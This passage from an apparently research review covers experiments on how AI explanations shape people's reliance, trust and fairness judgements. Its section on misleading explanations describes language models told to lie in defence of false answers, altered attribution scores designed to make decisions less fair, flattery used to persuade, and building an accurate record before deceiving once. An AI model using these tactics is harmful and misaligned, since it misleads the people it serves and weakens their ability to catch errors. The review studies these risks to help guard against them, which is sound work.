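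When no sources were given, participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically. Judged by user satisfaction alone, the explanations would therefore have looked very successful, even though they led people to follow more wrong answers as well as more right ones. They also made participants more confident in both cases. When Theta was wrong, explanations reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed the mistake, from 65% to 28%.

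Participants followed wrong answers so often partly because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed. The exact rates would probably differ for questions that people know more about.

### Neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive narratives

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether narrative explanations improve decisions and whether their persuasiveness matters. They recruited 320 people online and put 40 in each of eight groups. Four groups used census data to judge whether a person's income was above a threshold. The other four used 12 facts about a secondary-school student, such as study time and absences, to judge whether the student would pass a course.

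For each case, participants saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The model's predictions were right about 67% to 69% of the time for students and 72% to 76% for incomes. For each dataset, one group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it. The text appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot. Participants made their choice, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and then learned whether they were right. Each person judged 20 cases after six practice cases.

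The researchers preregistered predictions that more persuasive explanations would make decisions less accurate, increase reliance on the AI and weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. The results did not support any of these predictions as stated. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four kinds of help (p = 0.44), and there was no evidence that explanations affected the link between confidence and accuracy. Reliance did differ (p = 0.03), but it did not rise steadily with persuasiveness. Participants followed the AI significantly more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone (p = 0.03). The increase for persuasive explanations did not reach significance, and reliance declined with the extremely persuasive ones.

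Marusich and colleagues suggest that the extreme versions, in which they found exaggerated and manipulative language, may not have convinced people. This fits the results of *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 304 people that varied how detailed and how confident an AI's answers were. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also changed people's beliefs but were less likely to make them switch sides.

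Further analyses, which Marusich and colleagues label as exploratory, looked at why extra reliance did not make people more accurate. With only a prediction, participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so participants seemed less able to tell them apart. Two other patterns point the same way:

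- People took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though the clock started only when the whole text was on the screen.
- About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only the prediction, and 31% with neutral explanations. The figures were 23% with persuasive explanations and 24% with extremely persuasive ones, but these differences were not statistically significant.

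The experiment found no difference in accuracy, but it may have been too small to detect one. If the AI is right 70% of the time and explanations make people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 points more often, the formula above gives a gain in accuracy of only 2 points. With 80 people for each kind of help, a comparison between two kinds has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.44 standard deviations or more, which is about 4.4 points if participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. The experiment also had no group that decided alone, so it could not measure how much the AI's predictions helped.

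### What larger collections of experiments show

Meta-analyses pool many experiments, so they can detect smaller effects. They usually express each effect in standard deviations to make results from different tasks comparable. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27. Both cover tasks in which people choose between fixed categories.

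| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no AI | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| AI with explanation against AI alone | 0.07 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16) |

Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's prediction. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one percentage point. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it, far more than Marusich and colleagues had.

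Even that small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The benefit of explanations was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk experiments, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). The benefit did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases.

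Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (effect size 0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

Their newer analysis appears to reach a different result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Again, people with AI outperformed people alone, but not the better of people alone or AI alone. This time, however, the improvement over people alone was larger when the AI explained itself (p = 0.002). The finding is exploratory, with no correction for the number of factors tested. It also compares experiments that had explanations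 with others that did not, and these may have differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It therefore does not show that adding an explanation to a given recommendation improves decisions, which is what Schemmer and colleagues and Haag examined.

The average effect could be near zero even if explanations have large positive effects in some settings and large negative effects in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Asking when explanations help is therefore more useful than asking whether they help on average.

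### When an explanation makes mistakes easy to find

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people check an AI's answer when checking takes little effort. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and chooses by weighing the effort and benefits of each option. Accepting takes the least effort but risks a mistake. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives people no new reason to check. They argue that this was true of many earlier experiments. In one, participants estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI's explanation listed estimates for individual ingredients that were about as hard to judge.

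They tested this account in five maze studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. The explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, the explanations made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), explanations reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also improved accuracy. Following a highlighted line to see whether it crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes too, but did not find one. In later studies, overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow or when correct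 answers earned more money.

This is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but mazes are unusual because a mistaken explanation contains visible proof of the mistake, such as a path that crosses a wall. A loan explanation contains no comparable proof. If SHAP gives income a contribution of −0.13 and debt −0.07, a loan officer can't tell from those numbers whether the applicant would have repaid. To check the recommendation, the officer would have to assess the whole application again.

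A written explanation sometimes contains evidence that its answer is wrong. Theta wrongly answered yes to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share less than half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* contradicted themselves in this way, and participants were more accurate when they saw one of these than when they saw a consistent explanation for a wrong answer. A better writer would have removed the contradiction and left the wrong answer, making the explanation more plausible and the mistake harder to catch.

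### When an explanation can add information

Explanations also cannot help much if people already use all the relevant information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to measure how much room there is for improvement. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often every combination of facts goes with each outcome and always makes the best choice. Let R be this decision-maker's average score, X the facts of the case, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation. If the explainer calculates Z only from X and Ŷ, then

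R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who could already work out everything in it. If X includes all the model's inputs, the prediction adds nothing either. Real people are not ideal, so explanations can still help them, but only by helping them notice or make better use of facts they already have.

Guo and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how people decide without explanations before testing any. Suppose 70% of a bank's applicants repay their loans. A loan officer who approved everyone would be right 70% of the time, and one who made the best possible use of the applications would be right 85% of the time, so the information in the applications can raise accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Now suppose an ideal decision-maker who saw only the officers' decisions could be right 82% of the time. The officers' decisions then already reflect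 most of the useful information in the applications, and the further information an explanation could bring out would add only 3 points. An experiment on these officers would probably find no benefit, however good the explanations were.

This helps to explain why two earlier experiments had different results. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided judgements contained little useful information. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, which they could already do well enough that explanations had little to add. The effects on accuracy ranged from −2 points to 1 point. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, reports that explanations in the second experiment made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

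In the fake-review experiment, however, highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points, although random highlights contain no information about the review or the model. Perhaps they made participants read more carefully or follow the AI more often. Either way, much of the improvement may not have come from the content of the explanations, and an experiment without random highlights would not have shown this.

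The proof also applies only to readers who have all the facts of the case, as a loan officer may, and it takes the model as given. A faithful explanation can still give an applicant new information about the model itself, such as whether it uses gender. Guo and colleagues tested a similar task, in which the decision-maker had to work out whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. Explanations that listed three to five of the model's internal features raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points, but a language model stood in for the human decision-makers.

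### The illusion of understanding

Psychologists have observed the illusion of understanding with everyday objects too. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people were confident they understood how things like zippers and bicycles work, but lost that confidence when they had to explain them in detail. Chromik and colleagues later found that people who read explanations of an AI model felt they understood it, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people consistently rated their understanding lower after trying to apply it.

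The illusion is not universal, as the same survey describes explanations that improved people's actual understanding without significantly changing how much they felt they understood. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants' ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand corresponded to how well they had understood what it stated. These findings may be compatible, because a reader can correctly judge that a sentence such as "a higher income would have led to approval" is clear and still be wrong about how the model would treat somebody else.

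Narratives may improve real understanding. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who read stories based on SHAP values understood the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw values. General readers also found the stories more convincing in 93% of cases. But the stories had no effect on whether people agreed with the AI, so understanding a model better does not necessarily change people's decisions.

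A simple test can show whether a person understands a model's decision or only feels that they do. If an applicant has read that the bank refused their loan because of debt, a researcher can describe a second applicant with less debt and a lower income and ask what the model would decide. Asking only whether the refusal letter was clear would not show whether the applicant understood the decision.

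### Noticing discrimination

Fairness ratings have the same weakness as trust ratings, because a higher rating is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Suppose 70% of readers consider a fair model fair and 50% consider a biased one fair. If explanations raise these figures to 85% and 80%, both models seem fairer, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, so the explanations would have made readers worse at recognising discrimination. An experiment can detect this only if it includes both a fair system and a biased one.

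An experiment should also separate the system's fairness from the participant's own result. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers told crowdworkers that an algorithm had examined their work history and had either passed or failed them for a special qualification. Some saw error rates that were similar across demographic groups, and others saw rates that differed, taken from a real computer vision system. With this design, researchers can check whether people who benefit from a biased algorithm still recognise the bias.

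People's own results seem to affect their judgement of fairness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with five styles of written explanation, including ones based on similar cases, on the influence of each input and on the results of an audit. Explanations generally improved understanding, but perceived fairness depended more on whether the decision was favourable than on the style of explanation. Complaints are therefore an unreliable guide to discrimination, because someone refused by a fair model may complain, while someone who gets a loan because of a biased model has little reason to question it.

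*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment on predicting reoffending in which people's reactions to different styles of explanation depended partly on their existing views and on the criteria they used to judge an algorithm's fairness. An explanation that puts a long criminal record first might therefore reassure one reader and alarm another, even if both understand it.

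People can sometimes recognise differences in fairness. Rasel and colleagues also describe a study that simulated shortlisting job candidates, in which participants rated algorithms as fairer when they really were fairer. A shortlist covers several candidates at once, which may make unequal treatment easier to see.

An individual explanation offers no such comparison. In the hiring test by Karvonen and Marks, Todd Baker's rejection looked reasonable until one read the explanation for Tamika Williams, who had the same résumé. The cost-of-checking account suggests that few people will detect such discrimination, because a rejected candidate would need to find a nearly identical person and get that person's explanation too. A feature attribution that lists gender makes the problem easier to notice, but when gender is not listed, readers may wrongly conclude that the decision was fair. The retrained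 income model of Begley and colleagues would have encouraged this mistake.

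## Experiments with explanations designed to mislead

When an explanation given in good faith misleads people, the cause is usually a mistake by the AI, but whoever controls an explanation can also make it misleading on purpose. Researchers have tested deliberately misleading explanations by instructing language models to defend false answers, and by altering attribution scores until readers were likely to make a particular decision. Readers may not be able to tell a mistake from a deception, because a language model can write the same paragraph in both cases. But a deceiver can also choose the wording, the evidence and the timing.

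### What false reasons add to a false answer

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, measured how much more convincing a false answer becomes when an AI system gives a deceptive reason for it. They recruited 1,192 people online, about half to judge news headlines and the rest to judge trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and could revise each rating after seeing an AI system's verdict. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason. With or without reasons, about half of the verdicts were deceptive, meaning that they called a true statement false or a false one true.

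GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations by completing the phrase "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". The researchers generated several explanations for each headline and filtered them for quality, as a careful propagandist might. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. The deceptive explanation said that the organisation would publicise its campaign with a nationwide bus tour.

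The regression results for headlines imply these average ratings after the AI's verdict:

| Verdict | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The deceptive label caused most of the shift in belief. Adding a deceptive explanation moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction, for both true and false headlines. (The coefficients emphasised in the paper, 0.32 and −0.72, are larger because they are interaction terms, which compare the effect of explanations under deceptive and honest verdicts.) Although 0.25 points is not much on a five-point scale, it was enough to make participants find false headlines more credible than true ones on average. With deceptive labels alone, they still found the true ones more credible.

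For trivia, explanations made no significant difference, although deceptive labels alone changed ratings more than they did for headlines. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have little invested in trivia and so accept a label without needing reasons. If so, deceptive explanations have the most effect when people would otherwise resist the label.

The researchers also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The one about the bus tour was invalid, because Planned Parenthood could have launched a tour without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". Invalid deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones (p = 0.02). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to recognise invalid arguments could help protect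 them.

The evidence for this is thin because there were only 11 false headlines, and just four of them had a valid deceptive explanation. A valid argument can also be a bad one. One true headline was that the Florida House had passed a bill creating an election police force, and its deceptive explanation was just a denial of this. That counts as valid because the premise and the conclusion are the same. A reader has to know what happened in Florida to reject this explanation, and training in logic would not help.

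People increasingly get explanations in conversation, where they can ask questions and object. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with conversational advisers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie.

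The third experiment had 420 participants, all students. The last conversation was always about a question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Some participants got a one-line hint with the adviser's answer instead of a conversation. People switched to the wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a hint. The adviser's reasons may not account for the whole difference, since an adviser can also build rapport and respond to objections in a conversation.

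### Attribution scores that make decisions less fair

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) altered an AI's attribution scores to try to make the people who read them treat one group worse. They left the AI's recommendations unchanged. This differs from fairwashing, which makes an unfair model look fair.

They first had to predict how people respond to such scores. They recruited 272 people for four tasks: judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic. Participants saw the AI's recommendation with scores from SHAP or LIME, some of which the researchers had randomly hidden or exaggerated. For each task, the researchers then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the facts of the case,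 the recommendation and the scores. The networks' predictions were right 65% to 79% of the time.

Next they set a target decision for every case. In the income task, the target was a high income for every man and a low income for every woman. In the reoffending task, the target was that every Black defendant would reoffend and no white defendant would. A program started with random scores and adjusted them step by step to increase the neural network's estimate of how likely the target decision was. The altered scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation.

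The program could change the scores freely as long as their total still favoured the AI's prediction. Suppose the AI predicts a high income for a woman, and the ordinary scores are +0.40 for her occupation, +0.20 for her education and −0.10 for her working hours, a total of +0.50. The program might replace these with +0.35, −0.10 and −0.20. The new total of +0.05 still favours a high income, but two of the three factors now count against her, so a reader might overrule the AI. The program altered the scores without using the AI model, so they contained no information about the model beyond the direction of its recommendation.

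New participants then each judged 15 cases with either ordinary or altered scores. Between 65 and 92 people per task saw the altered ones. Li and Yin compared false positive and false negative rates between groups. In the income task, the false negative rate is the share of high earners whom participants wrongly judge to be low earners. Altered scores significantly worsened the difference in false positive rates in the income and reoffending tasks, with a borderline result for toxicity, and the difference in false negative rates in the bias task. Only three of the eight comparisons were significant, so the method did not work reliably. But it needed data from only 42 to 80 people per task and no access to the AI model, so a company that supplies only the screen on which a recommendation appears could use it. Li and Yin did not test a group without explanations, so part of the difference between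 the results for altered and ordinary scores could have arisen because SHAP and LIME made decisions fairer.

Participants rated the altered scores about as highly as the ordinary ones for usefulness, transparency and four other qualities. Li and Yin conclude that people generally do not notice anything abnormal. This goes a little too far, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and the survey did not ask whether anything seemed wrong. Still, a bank that checked its explanations with a satisfaction survey would probably have missed the change. The same method can also steer people towards better decisions.

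### Wrong answers that keep readers' trust

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked how much trust people lose in an AI's answer when it is wrong but comes with a persuasive explanation. They measure this with the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = average trust in wrong answers − average trust in right answers

Participants rate their trust from 1 to 7. Suppose four readers give a right answer ratings of 6, 5, 5 and 4, an average of 5.0, and a wrong answer ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 4, an average of 4.5. The gap is the wrong answer's average minus the right answer's, or −0.5. Readers who could always recognise a wrong answer might rate their trust in right answers at 7 and in wrong ones at 1, for a gap of −6. A gap of zero means their trust doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more.

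The experiment had 205 participants, who each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The language model Llama 3.3 wrote the explanations to order, with four properties that the researchers varied:

- the reasoning, such as an analogy, a list of steps or a counterfactual
- the evidence, which could be citations and statistics, equations or neither
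- the tone, which could be neutral, flattering or empathetic
- the format, which could be plain text or text with visual emphasis.

The epiglottis folds down to keep food out of the airway. One explanation supported the false claim that it moves upward, and cited a well-known physiology textbook with its ISBN.

| Ratings | Wrong answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.43 | 4.81 | −0.38 |
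| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Participant relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

Across all ratings, participants trusted wrong answers about nine-tenths as much as right ones, measured from the bottom of the scale. Fan and colleagues emphasise the second row, where trust in right and wrong answers was almost identical. But this row covers only the 65% of ratings that participants attributed to the explanation. Someone who knew that an answer was wrong would probably have cited their own knowledge instead, so their rating would not appear here. The remaining ratings come largely from people who couldn't tell, which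 makes a small gap likely. The figure for all ratings is therefore a better summary.

Explanations that sounded like an expert earned the most trust. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally earned more trust than a flattering or empathetic one. The researchers also ranked combinations of the four properties, but this ranking is much less reliable. Fifteen of the 20 combinations at the top and bottom used equations or proofs, which appeared only in questions on mathematics and logic. Each of these combinations therefore had few ratings, and averages of a few ratings are often extreme by chance.

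Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much people would have trusted the wrong answers without one. It also measured how much trust people reported, not whether they would have acted on the answer. The participants came from a university and an online marketplace for paid tasks, and the gap varied with their age and education. Doctors might have trusted the wrong medical answers less.

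### Advisers with a record

Jones and colleagues tested whether people stop following an adviser who repeatedly gives bad advice by varying the adviser's record over the first four conversations. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, and an unhelpful one argued for the wrong answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

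| Last question | Feedback, helpful adviser | Feedback, unhelpful adviser | No feedback, helpful adviser | No feedback, unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| Participant was confident and right | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |

The percentages show how often participants adopted the adviser's answer. The first row comes from two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, in which the adviser's last answer was right about half the time. The second row comes from the third experiment, in which that answer was always wrong.

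People became much more cautious about an unhelpful adviser when they received feedback. Without it, four wrong answers in a row did not significantly reduce the adviser's influence; the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Similarly, the trust ratings collected by Fan and colleagues fell by only about 0.005 points per question, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

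An adviser's good record can also lead people to abandon correct answers. Among participants with the helpful adviser, those who had seen it proved right four times gave up a correct answer they were sure of in 67% of cases, compared with 38% for those who received no feedback. Someone who wanted to deceive people once, on an important matter, could therefore gain by being accurate until then.

People sometimes followed advisers they distrusted. In the first experiment, participants who had received feedback followed the unhelpful adviser 61% of the time, but afterwards rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. The participants also thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely reasons for the adviser's wrong answers, although it was following instructions to mislead them.

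The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers recruited from among the participants. All 263 decision-makers received feedback. They ended up with the answer their adviser had argued for in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of conversations with a person. On the last question, they ended up with GPT-5's answer 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 55% of the time if it had been right in two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

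This does not show that GPT-5 is more persuasive than a doctor or a loan officer. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and the researchers assigned their positions at random. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when their assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Advisers who defend a correct answer this badly may get little credit for being right. GPT-5's influence did not depend on being mistaken for a person, since 94% of the people who talked to it recognised it as an AI.

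### Flattery

Jones and colleagues also looked for features of conversations that were associated with successful persuasion. They had a language model label 3,563 conversations for features such as flattery, mathematical arguments and false statements, and checked a sample of its labels against their own. In conversations where an AI adviser disagreed with the participant, the adviser's odds of success were 1.83 times as high when it used flattery, with the other features held constant. For example, if advisers succeeded 70% of the time without flattery, they would succeed 81% of the time with it.

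An adviser might flatter people because they are already being persuaded. To reduce this problem, the researchers also ran an analysis that used only the adviser's first message and adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. In that analysis, the odds of persuasion were 2.49 times as high with flattery. This result makes an effect of flattery more plausible, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the advisers may still have flattered people who were easier to persuade.

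Fan and colleagues did vary tone deliberately, and found that flattering explanations earned less trust than neutral ones in most subjects. The two results may be compatible. An adviser in a conversation can praise something the person has actually said, whereas "Great question!" in a written explanation may sound false because the reader has not asked one. The measured outcomes also differ, and people might rate a flatterer as less trustworthy but still adopt the flatterer's answer. An experiment that randomly told conversational advisers to flatter or not, and recorded both trust and decisions, could show whether the results conflict.

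Flattery is not necessary for persuasion. GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

The studies also differ on the effect of appealing to authority. Citations increased trust in the written explanations, but advisers who appealed to authority in conversation were less likely to succeed. That link disappeared when the researchers controlled for the other features. The advisers appealed to authority more often when people disagreed with them, so these appeals were probably a sign of resistance rather than its cause.

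### Whether truth has an advantage

If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, people have some protection even from a system that tries to mislead them. The four studies seem to conflict on whether true claims are easier to defend, partly because they made different comparisons.

| Study | Deception | Compared with | Main result | Advantage for truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | False labels with false reasons | False labels alone | Belief in headlines moved another 0.25 points on a 5-point scale | Apparently the reverse |
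| Li and Yin | Altered attribution scores | SHAP and LIME | Less fair decisions in 3 of 8 comparisons | Not tested |
| Fan and colleagues | Persuasive explanations of wrong answers | Explanations of right answers | Wrong answers kept about nine-tenths of the trust | On easy questions but not on hard ones |
| Jones and colleagues | Conversations in favour of wrong answers | One-line hints | 42% switched to the wrong answer, against 17% | When people were confident |

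Danry and colleagues report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, changing ratings by 0.29 points more for false headlines and 0.40 points more for true ones. But people already leaned towards the truth before they saw any explanation, so honest explanations had less room to change their ratings. Based on the reported averages, false headlines probably started at about 2 on the scale from 1 to 5. An honest explanation could then lower the rating by at most about 1 point, while a deceptive one could raise it by about 3. So the result does not show that the deceptive explanations were better arguments. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance.

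Jones and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant. Pooling the first and last conversations from all four experiments, they found that AI advisers succeeded 81% of the time when they argued for a true answer and 71% when they argued for a false one. In their statistical model, the advantage of arguing for a true answer was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The advantage grew almost entirely because people who were right to begin with became much harder to persuade as their confidence rose. Confidence made less difference for people who were wrong.

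Some false answers are also hard to defend for long. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, but some AI advisers had to argue for day 5, and they conceded in 54% of those conversations. Across all the experiments, advisers conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one. Concessions explain part of the overall advantage. Without them, it was no longer quite significant (p = 0.053), but the link with confidence remained.

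People who saw only a one-line hint were no more likely to adopt it when it was true than when it was false. In the third experiment, people without feedback adopted true hints 25% of the time and false ones 32% of the time on the first four questions. A bare hint gives people nothing to examine, whereas an argument for a false answer may contain a flaw they can find.

True answers had a larger advantage when the advisers were human. On the last question of the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. More skilled persuaders may make up for having a weaker case, which would mean that the protection shrinks as language models improve. But the difference in this advantage between GPT-5 and the human advisers was not statistically significant. Any advantage among AI advisers may also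 arise because models argue better for the answers they would have given anyway, which are usually the true ones.

Fan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Trust in wrong answers fell a lot when the questions were easy or people used their own knowledge, but did not fall when the questions were hard. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, which is based on the effort of checking, may explain this, because truth can help only people who have some way to check. An applicant whose refusal letter lists three unpaid debts knows whether she has them, but she can't check a claim that the debts affected the model's decision more than her postcode did.

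However, high confidence was not a reliable sign of knowledge in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those high-confidence answers were wrong. The questions were chosen because many people get them wrong, so people may judge their own knowledge better in everyday life. But people also tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, which is where truth had the least advantage.

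### From paid tasks to real use

In all four studies, the researchers arranged the deception themselves. The results therefore show what can happen once someone decides to mislead people, but a figure such as 67% is not an estimate of how often AI systems deceive their users.

People may have been easier to mislead in these experiments than they would be elsewhere. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up and did not pay them more for correct answers, whereas someone deciding whether to have an operation would have good reason to seek a second opinion. Li and Yin did offer a bonus for accuracy above 85% and still found effects, but the bonus was only a dollar. People may also defend their views on politics or religion more firmly than their answers to physics puzzles.

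Other features of the experiments may have made people harder to mislead. The consent form in the conversation experiments disclosed that the study involved some deception, and the instructions told participants to think critically because the adviser might be wrong. A bank trying to mislead its customers would give neither warning. The headline experiment used GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models. The conversations lasted at most five minutes, and the advisers knew almost nothing about the people they were talking to, whereas a company that has served a customer for years knows much more.

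These experiments also apply to systems that nobody is using to deceive. A language model that defends its own mistake may well write the kind of explanation that Fan and colleagues tested, and readers respond to the text, whatever the intention behind it. But participants in that study saw wrong answers three-quarters of the time, and few people would keep using a system that was wrong so often. If a system were wrong 5% of the time, people would see fewer false explanations but have more reason to trust each one.

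The main gap in the evidence is on explanations that mislead using only true statements. When the AI advisers had to defend a false answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations. Only 51 of all 3,563 conversations, including those with human advisers, contained misleading statements but no false ones. Many of the deceptive explanations of headlines also contained invented facts, and the altered attribution scores were fabricated. An auditor who compares a lender's stated reasons with the model is more likely to catch invented reasons than a truthful explanation that cites income and leaves out gender, as in the earlier fairwashing case.

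None of the four studies tested that kind of selection. An experiment could show one group of participants the counterfactuals about both income and gender, show another group only the income counterfactual, and count how many people in each group would appeal.

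## Which readers are affected most

An average can hide large differences between readers. When 42% of participants give up a correct answer after talking to a deceptive adviser, everyone may be equally at risk, or some people may almost always give in while others rarely do. Researchers have looked for such differences by comparing subgroups within experiments and by interviewing and observing people at work. The make-up of study samples also shows which readers the research has left out.

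### Age, education and trust in AI

Fan and colleagues, whose participants trusted wrong answers nearly as much as right ones, also found that younger and less educated participants were worse at telling the two apart. They again measured this with the trust miscalibration gap, which is close to zero when people barely tell right answers from wrong ones and more negative the better they do so. The gap was −0.14 for participants aged 18 to 24, about −0.6 for those aged 45 to 64 and −1.07 for those aged 65 or over. It was −0.19 for participants with less formal education, −0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree and −0.59 for those with a master's. The less educated participants relied more on the explanation and less on what they already knew.

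These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Only five participants were 65 or older. Fan and colleagues treated every rating as independent, so the p-value for this group (below 0.001) comes from 200 ratings by those five. Five other people could easily have given a different result. The age and education results may also reflect a single finding, because some participants came from a university, where most students are young and do not yet have a degree.

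Whether readers who trust AI strongly are more vulnerable depends on the measure. Participants with strong trust in AI before the experiment rated wrong answers 4.61 on average, the highest of any trust group, so Fan and colleagues count them among the most vulnerable. But they rated right answers 5.78, and this gap of 1.17 points was also the largest of any trust group, which means they were the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. If people act on an answer once their trust passes some fixed level, trusting readers will accept more wrong answers but also reject fewer right ones. Whether that makes them worse off depends on how often the AI is wrong.

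### Willingness to think it through

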